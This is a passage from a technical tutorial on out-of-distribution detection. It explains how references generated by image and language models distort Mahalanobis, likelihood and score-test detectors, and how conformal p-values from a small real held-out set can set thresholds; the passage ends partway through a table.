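The matrix $I$ is the Fisher information, which is by definition an average over the model's own samples. The average gradient over those samples is zero, so $I$ is also the gradients' covariance. The score is therefore a squared Mahalanobis distance in gradient space, with the model's own samples as the reference distribution.

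In practice, Bergamin and colleagues estimate the matrix from the training images rather than from model samples. They keep only the diagonal, since a full matrix over all the parameters of a large network would be too big to invert, and compute it by averaging squared gradients over those images. They say that samples would seem more sensible but take a lot of computation to draw from models that work pixel by pixel.

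Besides saving time, this shortcut may remove an error caused by the model's poor fit. When the diagonal is estimated from the training images, the average score of those images equals the number of parameters, however badly the model fits. In the 100-dimensional example, if the parameters are the 100 means, the scores of real inputs should average 100 if the model were correct. They would average 83 with the true Fisher information and 100 with the estimate from real data, so the estimate removes the error that the wrong standard deviation would cause. Nobody has compared the two versions in these experiments, so we don't know how much this matters for real image models.

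The reference does matter in some cases. When Bergamin and colleagues replaced the matrix with the identity, so that every parameter counted equally, some models trained on SVHN or handwritten digits did worse than chance. The diagonal estimate was much more reliable in those cases.

The two tests can catch different anomalies. If the model is a standard Gaussian in many dimensions, an input exactly at the mean has a gradient of zero, so the score test misses it, while the typicality test flags its very high likelihood. Now take two inputs whose coordinates are all positive but otherwise follow the Gaussian. Each has an ordinary likelihood, but their gradients point in similar directions and add up instead of cancelling, which the score test detects. To combine the tests, Bergamin and colleagues convert each result to a p-value, the share of held-out real images with a more extreme result,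 and add the logarithms using Fisher's method:

$$X^2 = -2(\ln p_{\text{typicality}} + \ln p_{\text{score}})$$

The table gives AUROC for single images.

| Model | ID data | OOD data | Low likelihood | Typicality | Score test | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.076 | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.937 |
| PixelCNN++ | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.155 | 0.646 | 0.641 | 0.683 |
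| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.862 | 0.766 | 0.861 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.551 | 0.569 | 0.578 |

Comparing a likelihood with an expected value makes a misleading score useful when the OOD images are very different from the training images. On CIFAR-100, all the scores perform close to chance and far worse than the classifier-based detectors in the previous section.

### Sampling text from almost nothing

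A language model also assigns a likelihood to any text and can generate samples for comparison. The simplest way to generate them is to start from only the beginning-of-sequence token, as Williams and colleagues did for compression. When a sample was too short, they joined several together until each example had 2,048 tokens.

Such samples cover whatever the model learned to write. The first three that Williams and colleagues print from Gemma 2B, a small Google model, are an encyclopedia-style entry about a rifle, an advertisement for a Mercedes dealer in Houston and a forum post about a poll on cars. Samples this varied from a general model would suit a background reference better than a foreground one. A short prompt can steer the samples towards one domain, but someone has to write or choose it. Williams and colleagues avoided prompts because prompting would introduce bias and require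 external data.

They also measured how closely the samples resembled real text. In the table, n-gram diversity is the share of short word sequences that are unique.

| Model | Text | Perplexity | n-gram diversity | Share of vocabulary used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Own samples | 7.2 | 0.59 | 7% |
| Gemma 2B | C4 (web text) | 19.3 | 0.63 | 10% |
| Gemma 2B | WikiText (Wikipedia) | 14.9 | 0.65 | 9% |
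| Llama 3.1 8B | Own samples | 6.3 | 0.58 | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | C4 (web text) | 8.7 | 0.62 | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | WikiText (Wikipedia) | 6.8 | 0.65 | 16% |

The samples are mostly fluent but less varied than either real dataset. A detector that used only these samples as its reference could therefore treat ordinary but less common words as unusual.

The compression results look more favourable. When Williams and colleagues pruned Phi-2, 16 of its own samples preserved slightly more accuracy than 128 examples from C4. But compression tests the samples' likeness to real text only indirectly, and for some methods very weakly. When Phi-2 was quantized, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, calibrating on random tokens instead of C4 reduced accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points. The same change reduced accuracy by 3.4 to 4.2 points when the model was pruned.

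### Which way the gap goes for text

The models assign real text a lower likelihood (higher perplexity) than their own samples, which corresponds to a positive entropy gap. The difference between C4 and the samples is roughly 1 nat per token for Gemma 2B and 0.3 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured the gap more directly and found the opposite sign. They gave base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, the first 128 tokens of a real document and compared the entropy of the model's continuations with its average loss on the real continuation. On Wikipedia articles, stories and programming solutions, entropy was clearly higher than loss across models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, so human continuations were more predictable to the models than the models' own.

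The two results don't have to contradict each other. Cao and colleagues compare continuations of the same documents, whereas C4 may be harder to predict than the mix of text Gemma was trained on. The comparison by Cao and colleagues is the better measure of the gap for a known domain. A developer who samples from only a start token and tests documents from one source is closer to the situation of Williams and colleagues, where a difference in subject matter adds to the model's errors.

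The gap also grows with the length of the text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already found that the entropy of each new word rises as GPT-2, an early large language model, generates more text. Cao and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors. A model occasionally generates a rare token that it hardly saw in training. That token becomes part of the context for everything after it, so the text becomes less and less predictable. The loss on human text stays roughly constant as length increases, so a reference made from long samples can be wrong for short texts, and vice versa.

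Larger models reduce the problem only slowly. In a simplified model of this process, the chance of generating a token that appeared only once among $m$ training tokens falls in proportion to $m^{1/\alpha-1}$, where $\alpha$ describes how quickly word frequencies fall from common to rare words. For ordinary text $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the chance barely falls as $m$ grows. For code $\alpha$ is about 1.5, so the chance falls as $m^{-1/3}$. This roughly matches the measurements, in which the gap shrank very slowly for stories and Wikipedia articles and at a moderate rate for code as models grew. With an exponent of −0.1, reducing the gap by a factor of ten would take ten billion times as much data.

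Instruction tuning reduces entropy, and in the largest models Cao and colleagues tested, it did so enough to reverse the sign of the gap. Lowering the temperature or changing other decoding settings can also reduce entropy. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026), a small study of two commercial and academic services, likewise found less entropy per word in generated text than in a corpus of American English. It adds only modest support, because it estimated entropy from the text rather than from the models' probabilities, and its author calls for further investigation.

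In theory, a developer could remove the gap without making the model worse at predicting human text. One way is to raise the probability of every complete text to the same power and then rescale, but rescaling requires a sum over all possible texts. Cao and colleagues prove that adjusting each token's probability according to the expected entropy of what follows would also work, given an accurate predictor of that entropy, but they describe their procedure as impractical. For now, a developer can't assume the size or sign of the gap for a particular language model.

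### A second model as the background

A developer who has fine-tuned a language model can avoid the entropy problem by comparing it with the model it started from. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, score a text $x$ by the ratio of the two likelihoods:

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(x)}$$

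A high ratio means fine-tuning made the text less likely, which suggests the text doesn't belong to the new domain. The base model serves the same purpose as the background reference in relative Mahalanobis distance, but this method doesn't require drawing samples or estimating means or covariances.

For real data from the new domain, the average of $\log S$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,p_{\text{tuned}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})$$

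The entropy of the data cancels, and the entropy of the models doesn't appear. The average is negative whenever the fine-tuned model fits the domain better than the base model, even if neither is accurate enough for its samples to serve as a reference.

The ratio also removes much of the effect of length. Each additional token lowers a text's likelihood, so a long ordinary document can have a far lower likelihood than a short strange one. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on newsgroup posts and then tests the two texts below.

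| Text | Tokens | Negative log-likelihood, base | Negative log-likelihood, fine-tuned | $\log S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup post | 500 | 1,500 | 1,350 | −150 |
| Sentence from a film review | 20 | 100 | 104 | 4 |

By raw likelihood the review looks much more normal than the post, but the ratio ranks them correctly.

This probably happened in one of the experiments, where Zhang and colleagues used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, as ID data. They compared the ratio with low likelihood and with other researchers' reported results for a distance between embeddings from RoBERTa, an older language model. The values are AUROCs, and the first two methods used Llama 2 7B.

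| OOD data | Low likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Distance between embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 0.008 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| RTE (pairs of short texts) | 0.063 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.755 | 1.000 | 0.990 |

Likelihood failed badly on short texts and did much better on full reviews, as the length explanation predicts. The ratio and the distance between embeddings were both almost perfect throughout, so these tests are too easy to show which method is better. In an earlier study with smaller models, Jin and colleagues found that the ratio did worse than contrastive learning. Zhang and colleagues report that the ratio overtakes contrastive learning as models get larger.

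The choice of background still involves an assumption. If the true distribution of OOD inputs were known, the best possible score would be an input's likelihood under that distribution divided by its likelihood under the ID distribution, according to the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Using the ID likelihood alone amounts to assuming that every string of characters is equally likely as an outlier. Zhang and colleagues assume instead that outliers are meaningful human language, which the base model should represent well. This is reasonable for a misdirected question or an article from another field. But random characters or corrupted files may be unlike anything either model learned, in which case the ratio may not be high.

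Very short inputs are a problem too, because a few tokens rarely move the ratio far from its usual value. For question-answering systems, Zhang and colleagues therefore have the fine-tuned model answer the question, then score the question and answer together. In their example, MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems, was asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the United States. It calculated the percentage of states that have them and answered 30. They report that including the answer consistently improved detection for certain short questions.

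The answer alone may be misleading, however. Because the fine-tuned model wrote it, that model will on average give it a higher probability than the base model does, whether or not the question was ordinary. If answers are sampled without changing the model's probabilities, the average of $\log S$ for an answer given its question is

$$-\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot\,|\,q)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\cdot\,|\,q)\big) \le 0$$

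An irrelevant calculation could even lower the ratio, because MetaMath is much more likely than its base model to answer a factual question with arithmetic.

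## How generated references distort scores

A generated reference distorts scores when it differs from the ordinary cases the detector is used on. If the detector checks a model's outputs, a reference generated by the same model with the same settings can match those cases well. Distortion is more likely when the detector checks real images or human-written text, or when developers generate the reference with different settings from those they use to run the model.

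In the examples below, ordinary ID cases have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ in $d$ dimensions, and the detector uses plain MD unless stated otherwise.

### Too little spread

Decoding settings determine how a language model chooses each token from its predicted probabilities. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step and returns the most probable complete text it finds. Ren and colleagues used it for their translator, keeping 10 partial texts at a time. A temperature below 1 makes probable tokens even more probable, and truncated sampling excludes improbable ones. All these settings favour typical text, so the reference contains too few unusual but good examples.

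For a Gaussian, lowering the temperature to $T$ multiplies the covariance by exactly $T$. Language models apply the temperature to one token at a time, so this is only a rough guide for text. Suppose that the generated reference has the right mean but a covariance of $c\Sigma$, with $c$ below 1. Then

$$\mathrm{MD}(x;\mu,c\Sigma) = \frac{1}{c}\,\mathrm{MD}(x;\mu,\Sigma)$$

With $c = 0.8$, every ordinary case scores 25% too high. To see how many false alarms this causes, we can compare the distances with a chi-square distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, the usual choice according to the CBU statistics Wiki's *How do I detect multivariate outliers?*. The table shows the share of ordinary cases flagged when the threshold is set to flag 5% of the generated samples.

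| Dimensions | $c = 0.95$ | $c = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 15% |
| 100 | 10% | 50% |
| 1,024 | 32% | over 99.9% |

As with the entropy gap, the same error matters far more in high dimensions. PEGASUS-Large's embeddings have 1,024 dimensions, so correct scores average 1,024, with a standard deviation of only 45. With $c = 0.8$, the scores average 1,280.

Uniform shrinkage does not change the AUROC, because dividing every score by the same number preserves their order. When it occurs, real ordinary cases score higher than generated ones by a roughly constant factor.

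Uneven shrinkage changes the order of the scores. Suppose one feature measures a text's content and another its style, and both have variance 1 among ordinary texts. If the generated texts have variance 1 in content but only 1/4 in style, the detector gives style four times its proper weight.

| How OOD texts differ | AUROC, correct reference | AUROC, narrow reference |
|---|---|---|
| Content, by 2 standard deviations | 0.82 | 0.72 |
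| Style, by 2 standard deviations | 0.82 | 0.85 |

In the first row, ordinary variation in style masks the difference in content. In the second, the extra weight on style happens to help.

### How much narrower generated text is

A comparison of essays suggests that variance can shrink unevenly in practice. *emb-diversity* (2026) measured the average distance between pairs of essays in two groups, about 800 by humans and 800 by large language models on the same topics. For content, the average was 0.825 among human essays and 0.824 among generated ones, but for style it was 0.348 and 0.089. If these are cosine distances, which are proportional to the total variance, the generated essays had about the same variance in content as the human essays and about a quarter of the variance in style. The content and style measurements used different embedding models, so they don't show how much of this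 difference a particular detector would pick up.

Whether model text appears more or less diverse than human text can also depend on the measure. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found a lexical entropy of 3.342 for human news text and 3.221 to 3.284 for text from different models. But on a second measure of diversity, all but one model exceeded the human value. Pooling the output of all the models didn't close the lexical gap, because it mostly added more of the constructions that the models already shared.

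Training after pretraining can make a model's outputs less varied even when the decoding settings don't. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) asked two versions of Qwen3-14B the same 200 questions, sampling 10 answers to each at a temperature of 1. The base model's answers fell into 9.26 groups on average, and the instruction-tuned version's into 3.58. All 10 answers fell into one group for 1% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the tuned one. The grouping used shared word pairs, so it partly reflects wording rather than meaning.

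Other researchers report similar losses of diversity. Yang and Holtzman estimated that the number of plausible next steps as a model writes fell from about 12 in base models to 1.2 in aligned ones, according to *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026). Liu found that training on preferences between answers reduced diversity, while training on example answers preserved it, according to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026).

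None of this shows how diverse human answers to the same questions would be, a weakness of much of the evidence. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that 25 models often gave very similar answers to open-ended questions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that the earlier paper compared these answers only with answers to unrelated questions, which are bound to differ. Even answers that expressed different ideas passed that paper's similarity threshold 20% to 32% of the time because they responded to the same prompt. The pairs of model answers in the earlier paper passed two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't explain all of their similarity, but without human answers nobody can say whether people would be more varied.

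For a detector that checks outputs, the best remedy is to generate the reference with the same settings used in deployment. The developer then has to regenerate the reference whenever the settings change, and keep several if users can choose their own temperature.

If the detector checks human-written text, sampling at a temperature of 1 without truncation is a better start, preferably from a base model, though its outputs may be less coherent. Raising the temperature further is unlikely to help. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) reports that it adds more incoherence than novelty, and *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) argues that existing sampling rules often fail to recover meaningful diversity. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) proposes generating text with a base model and an aligned model together.

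Schaeffer and colleagues increased measured diversity by changing only the prompt. But a reference should be as diverse as the ordinary cases, and a prompt that asks for variety could easily make it more diverse than that.

### A shifted average

Generated text can differ from human text without being more uniform. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared the vocabulary of 240 people with that of four ChatGPT models on six measures. The models differed from people on all six, and the newer ones differed most, but ChatGPT-4.5 was more lexically diverse than the older models. A reference made from such text may vary widely and still be centered away from human text.

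Suppose the reference has the right covariance but its mean is $\mu + \delta$. The average score of an ordinary case is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x-\mu-\delta)^T\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu-\delta)\right] = d + \delta^T\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

The first term is the average MD with a correct reference. The cross term disappears because $x-\mu$ averages to zero, so the shift adds $\delta^T\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. If 1,024 uncorrelated features each shift by 0.1 standard deviations, this adds 10.2, and a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary cases flags about 8% of them. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations adds 92, and the threshold flags about 63%.

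A shift can also change the ranking, just as it can when a detector compares decoded outputs with a human-written reference. OOD cases become harder to detect if they lie in the direction of the shift, and easier if they lie in the opposite direction. For example, if a developer uses a chat model to write sample questions for a help desk, machine-written spam could look more normal than questions from real customers, because the spam resembles the chat model's style.

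A developer can check for a shift by subtracting the reference mean from each of a set of real ordinary cases and averaging the results. The average will be clearly different from zero if the reference has shifted, and near zero if it has only shrunk.

The remedy is to replace the reference mean with the mean of $n$ real cases and keep the generated covariance. This new mean has a sampling error that adds $d/n$ to the average score, so it improves on the generated mean only if

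$$n > \frac{d}{\delta^T\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

For the larger shift above, a mean estimated from 12 real cases adds less distance than the generated mean, and using 100 cases reduces the added distance from 92 to about 10. For the smaller shift, it takes more than 100 real cases to match the generated mean. The main effort is collecting real cases that represent normal use.

Without real cases, RMD can help if the same generator also generates the background reference. If both means shift by $\delta$ and the two references share a covariance, every RMD score changes by the same amount, $-2\,\delta^T\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{bg}-\mu_{fg})$. The ranking stays the same, but the threshold still needs correcting.

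### Groups the model seldom generates

A reference can describe the majority well and leave out a minority. Suppose 90% of messages to a helpline are in standard English and 10% are in a dialect. One feature separates the two groups. It averages 0 for standard English and 4 for the dialect, with a variance of 1 within each group. The developer's model writes only 1% of its sample messages in the dialect. In the table, each threshold flags 5% of the messages used to build the reference.

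| Reference | Standard English flagged | Dialect flagged | All messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian, real messages | 0.1% | 49% | 5% |
| One Gaussian, generated messages | 4% | 97% | 13% |
| One Gaussian per group | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Dialect speakers send 10% of the messages but account for 73% of the false alarms when the reference is generated. A developer might find the overall false-alarm rate of 13% tolerable without knowing that the system rejected nearly all dialect speakers.

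Even a single Gaussian fitted to real messages flags half of the dialect messages, so generation is not the only cause. Raising the threshold until the generated reference flags only 5% of real messages doesn't solve the problem. The detector still flags half of the dialect messages and almost no other real messages, and it now accepts OOD messages that lie between the two groups.

The distortion shows up as a second peak in the scores of ordinary cases, or as false alarms that share a language, subject or type of user. To find it, someone has to read the flagged cases rather than just count them.

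A reference can easily miss rare kinds of output. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% compared time to a river. Only 0.9% compared it to a book, so a random sample of 100 responses would have about a 39% chance of containing no book metaphors. Many of the rarer comparisons came from responses that listed several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons in the data appeared only in such responses. People may favour rivers too, so this doesn't prove that the models left anything out.

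The best remedy is to list the groups that matter, generate examples of each separately, and score a new case by its distance to the nearest group. This gives the last row of the table if the generated examples represent each group accurately. The developer has to know which groups exist and generate enough examples of each to estimate its covariance matrix. Generated examples of a minority group may also be too similar to one another. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* reports that outputs are especially homogeneous for minoritized groups, so the detector could still flag many genuine messages from these groups.

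### Failures inside the reference

A generated foreground can also contain the failures that the detector should catch. Ren and colleagues show the three CNN and Daily Mail articles whose summaries their combined score predicted to be the worst. For two of them, the summariser wrote "All images are copyrighted", and human raters gave both summaries the lowest possible rating. If the summariser also sometimes writes this sentence for BBC articles, a foreground made from its outputs will make the sentence look partly normal.

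Suppose a share $q$ of the foreground consists of this one failure. Along the direction that separates it from good summaries, let the good summaries have mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, and let the failure lie at $\Delta$. The mean of the whole foreground is then $q\Delta$ and its variance is $(1-q)\sigma^2 + q(1-q)\Delta^2$. The failure's squared distance along this direction is

$$\frac{(\Delta - q\Delta)^2}{(1-q)\sigma^2 + q(1-q)\Delta^2} = \frac{(1-q)\Delta^2}{\sigma^2 + q\Delta^2} < \frac{1-q}{q}$$

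A failure that makes up 1% of the foreground always has a squared Mahalanobis distance below 99, no matter how extreme it is. At 5%, the limit is 19. A failure 20 standard deviations from good summaries should score 400, but it would score 79 at 1% and 18 at 5%. For a single odd case among $n$, the limit is $n-1$. *Bounds for the largest Mahalanobis distance* (2006) derives similar limits for data with many dimensions.

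If every copy of the failure had the same embedding, the limit would apply to its entire MD. In 1,024 dimensions, a failure that made up 1% of the foreground would then score below 99, while good summaries would average about 1,024, so the failure would look more normal than any good summary. In practice, the embeddings also depend on the article, so copies differ somewhat and their total scores would be higher. An unusually low score for a bad output is still a useful warning sign.

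Statisticians call this masking, meaning that outliers distort the estimates enough to go undetected. *Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving* (2022) contrasts it with swamping, in which outliers make ordinary cases look abnormal. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) warns that a whole group of deformed factory parts could be missed this way. In a wine dataset in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017), no ordinary Mahalanobis distance was exceptionally large, but distances based on a more robust estimate clearly revealed eight outliers.

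Contamination is only a hypothesis for the gap between Hofmann and colleagues' output MD scores and Ren and colleagues', because neither paper reports how often the summariser fails on BBC articles. There is also reason to doubt it. *SummVis* (2021) found that two models trained on XSum both produced a stock phrase about a series of letters from journalists, and suggested that they had memorised it from the training summaries. If the copyright sentence also comes from the training summaries, Ren and colleagues' human-written foreground contains it too. Contamination could then explain the gap only if the summariser writes the sentence more often than it appears in the training summaries.

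The quickest remedy is to count outputs that occur more than once, read the most common ones and delete the failures, but this misses failures that vary in wording. A more thorough option is the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which searches for a subset of cases whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant and estimates the mean and covariance from that subset. The subset must contain slightly more than half of the cases. With 10,000 summaries and 1,024 dimensions, it must contain at least 5,512, so the method can discard up to 4,488. scikit-learn's *Robust covariance estimation and Mahalanobis distances relevance* recommends a robust estimator of this kind because the standard covariance estimate is very sensitive to outliers.

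MCD doesn't distinguish an unusual group of failures from an unusual group of messages by people who write differently. In the helpline example, it could discard the dialect messages and cause even more false alarms on them. I'd therefore read repeated outputs first, then use MCD mainly to find other outputs for a person to check.

### Refreshing the reference

Developers may want to update a reference as the model or its users change. If they generate a new reference from the same model, inputs, and settings, errors do not accumulate from one reference to the next, because each is a new estimate of the same distribution with the same bias.

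Feeding a detector's own decisions back into the reference can make the detector reject a growing share of ordinary cases. Suppose that at each refresh, a developer keeps only the cases the detector accepted and sets the new threshold to accept 95% of them. If the ranking of cases stays the same, the detector accepts $0.95^{k+1}$ of ordinary cases after $k$ refreshes. After 13 refreshes, it rejects about half of them. After each refresh, the detector appears to have a false-alarm rate of 5%, because the developer never tests it on the cases that earlier versions rejected.

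Keeping every case avoids this narrowing but lets the reference drift with the outputs. If the average output moves by 0.1 standard deviations in the same direction between refreshes, it will have moved by 2 after 20 refreshes. This shift would add 4 to the squared distance from a fixed reference but only 0.01 to the squared distance from the latest one, so the detector doesn't flag it.

Research on model collapse concerns a more serious loop, in which developers train each new model on the outputs of the last. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines collapse as the decline in a generative model's performance as training uses more and more synthetic data. Results on collapse apply to a reference only if the developer also retrains the generator, because estimating a mean and covariance from outputs doesn't change the model or what it generates later.

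If the developer retrains, small errors can compound. Suppose someone repeatedly fits a Gaussian to $n$ samples from the previous fit, dividing by $n$ to estimate the variance. After $T$ rounds, the expected variance is $(1-1/n)^T$ times the original. Over 100 rounds, it falls by about 1% with 10,000 samples per round and by about 63% with 100. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a lower bound on the damage in which the exponent grows with the square of the number of generations.

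Decoding settings can do much more harm than sampling noise. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 5,000 radiology reports and continued for four generations, with real reports making up 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the training data. It generated reports at temperature 0.7 with truncated sampling. A Gaussian sampled at that temperature would retain 24% of its variance after four rounds, even if every model learned its training data perfectly. Some of the lost variety in such experiments may therefore come from decoding.

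How much does it help to mix in real data? Sources seem to disagree. *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that even 1% changes the qualitative picture, while *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* cites a proof that the real share must be adequately high. A simple calculation shows how both can be right. Suppose each round's data contain a share $r$ of fresh real cases, and the rest come from a generator that keeps a fraction $c$ of the previous variance. If the means agree and real cases have variance 1, the variance settles at

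$$v = \frac{r}{1-(1-r)c}$$

With $c = 0.8$ and no real data, the variance falls to zero. If 1% of the data is real, the variance settles at 5% of its true value. It settles at 36% if 10% of the data is real, and at 83% if half is. A small share of real data therefore prevents total collapse, but the reference is still far too narrow to use.

Recent papers on repeated training mostly study how to use real data. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) looks for the best ratio of fresh real data to synthetic data in each round. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) argues that accumulating data from all earlier rounds, which others had proposed to prevent collapse, can't improve performance over time. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) selects 40,000 training images from a pool of 42,768 real and 10,000 synthetic ones. A model trained on images chosen by an entropy-based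 method did far better than one trained on the same number chosen at random.

Adding 0.1% of generated cases with $c = 0.8$ to a real reference has no practical effect on MD, because it reduces the reference's variance only from 1 to 0.9998. By contrast, *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

The safest way to refresh a reference is to keep the original along with a fixed set of ordinary inputs. When the model or its settings change, the developer runs the new version on those inputs and compares the new mean and covariance with the originals. Because the inputs are the same, any difference beyond sampling noise must come from the model or its settings. However, someone has to judge whether each change is acceptable, and the fixed inputs gradually become outdated as users' needs change.

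## Setting the threshold with a small set of real data

A developer who can't collect enough real data to fit a reference may still be able to collect a few hundred ordinary inputs. That is too few to estimate a covariance matrix in 1,024 dimensions, but a threshold depends only on scores, and each input gives one score. The inputs don't need labels or human-written answers. To check summaries, for example, the developer needs only ordinary articles, because the summariser writes the summaries.

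### From held-out scores to a threshold

The developer has to keep these inputs out of the reference and process them exactly as the system will process new cases, with the same prompt and decoding settings. The developer can't use the same input both to correct the reference mean and to set the threshold. With 299 inputs, a developer might use 100 for the mean and 199 for the threshold. In *How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction*, Chen and Li (2026) follow the same principle in regression. They use part of a small trusted sample to correct errors in synthetic labels and another part for the final calibration.

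The conformal p-value turns the held-out scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ into a decision rule. For a new case with score $s(x)$, it is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

The detector flags a case if $p(x)$ is at or below the target false-alarm rate. With 199 held-out inputs and a 5% target, it flags a case when at most nine held-out scores are as high or higher, which means the case must score above the tenth-highest held-out score.

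This relies on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the held-out cases and a new ordinary case is equally likely. The new case is then equally likely to take any of the 200 ranks, so it has a 10/200, or 5%, chance of ranking in the top ten. The argument doesn't depend on how the developer built the score, so it holds even if the reference is poor.

But the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible held-out sets, and a developer has only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that "unlucky" sets can give a persistently wrong rate. If scores have no ties, the standard deviation of the rate across held-out sets is $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95/(n+2)}$.

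| Held-out inputs | Flag a case that scores above the | Average false-alarm rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | highest held-out score | 5% | 4.8 points |
| 99 | 5th-highest | 5% | 2.2 points |
| 199 | 10th-highest | 5% | 1.5 points |
| 999 | 50th-highest | 5% | 0.7 points |

A 5% threshold needs at least 19 real inputs. With 18, the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, or 5.3%, so the detector would never flag anything. A 1% threshold needs at least 99.

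With 199 inputs, the false-alarm rate falls between 2.8% and 7.8% for about 90% of held-out sets and exceeds 5% for 46%. A developer who needs more certainty can use the sixth-highest score as the threshold instead, which lowers the average rate to 3% and the chance of exceeding 5% to about 6%. Bates and colleagues construct p-values that offer this kind of assurance at every threshold at once, but they detect somewhat fewer out-of-distribution inputs.

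The p-values of different test cases are also dependent, because they share one held-out set. This matters if a developer combines them to decide whether a whole batch is OOD. Bates and colleagues prove that Fisher's method, the sum of logarithms from the section on likelihoods, raises too many false alarms in this setting. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, it would flag about 20.5% of ordinary batches when the held-out set is large and each batch is three times its size. They also show how to correct the method's threshold.

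### When the guarantee doesn't apply

Exchangeability fails if the held-out inputs differ from the ordinary cases that arrive later. Generated inputs would bring back the false alarms described in the previous section, and training inputs would usually score too low. Real inputs also become outdated, and *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) notes that thresholds from earlier data may give the wrong detection rates once deployment conditions change.

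A change of source can have the same effect. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) uses conformal p-values from 3,000 real chest radiographs to identify generated ones. According to the paper, the method's false-alarm guarantee doesn't extend to images from other clinical collections or images processed afterwards.

### What a new threshold can't repair

If a generated reference is too narrow by the same factor in every direction, it still ranks cases correctly, so changing the threshold fully corrects the error.

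Uneven shrinkage, however, changes the ranking. The table shows the share of OOD texts detected in the earlier example, where the generated texts vary too little in style, after the developer sets each threshold to flag 5% of ordinary texts.

| How OOD texts differ | Correct reference | Narrow reference |
|---|---|---|
| Content, by 2 standard deviations | 42% | 13% |
| Style, by 2 standard deviations | 42% | 51% |

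The false-alarm rate is right in every cell, but the narrow reference misses most of the texts with unusual content. More held-out data would set the threshold more precisely but wouldn't change these figures.

### OOD cases among the held-out inputs

Since the held-out inputs have no labels, a few may be OOD without anyone noticing, which usually makes the detector too lenient. If four of the 199 inputs are OOD and score higher than all the others, the tenth-highest score is only the sixth-highest among the 195 ordinary inputs, so the average false-alarm rate falls to 6/196, or 3.1%. With ten such inputs, the threshold is the score of an OOD input.

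OOD inputs with low scores do much less damage. If the four OOD inputs scored below the threshold, the false-alarm rate would be 10/196, or 5.1%. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give a general bound that covers both cases. For $n_0$ ordinary and $n_1$ OOD inputs and a target rate $\alpha$, the false-alarm rate is at most

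$$\alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,(1-\alpha-F)$$

where $F$ is the average share of the OOD inputs that score at or below the threshold. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for particle physics, where traces of a real signal can leak into the background data. If the signal scores higher than the background, contamination costs detection power but doesn't create false discoveries.

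Deleting the highest scores can raise the false-alarm rate, because some of them belong to ordinary inputs. If all 199 inputs were ordinary and the developer deleted the top ten scores, the new threshold would be the 19th-highest original score, and the false-alarm rate would rise to 9.5%.

Label-Trim, the method in the contamination paper, has a person check the highest-scoring inputs and remove only those that are OOD. Its error bound holds only if the person checks at most $\alpha(n+1)$ inputs, which is ten for $n = 199$ and a 5% target.

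The paper's test of this used CIFAR-10 photographs as the normal class and six other image sets as OOD. The target false-alarm rate was 1%, and the baseline for detection was the contaminated set used unchanged.

| Treatment of the held-out set | False alarms, 3% contaminated | Relative detection | False alarms, 5% contaminated | Relative detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.4% | 1.00 |
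| Delete the highest scores unchecked | 2.7% | 2.79 | 3.6% | 4.16 |
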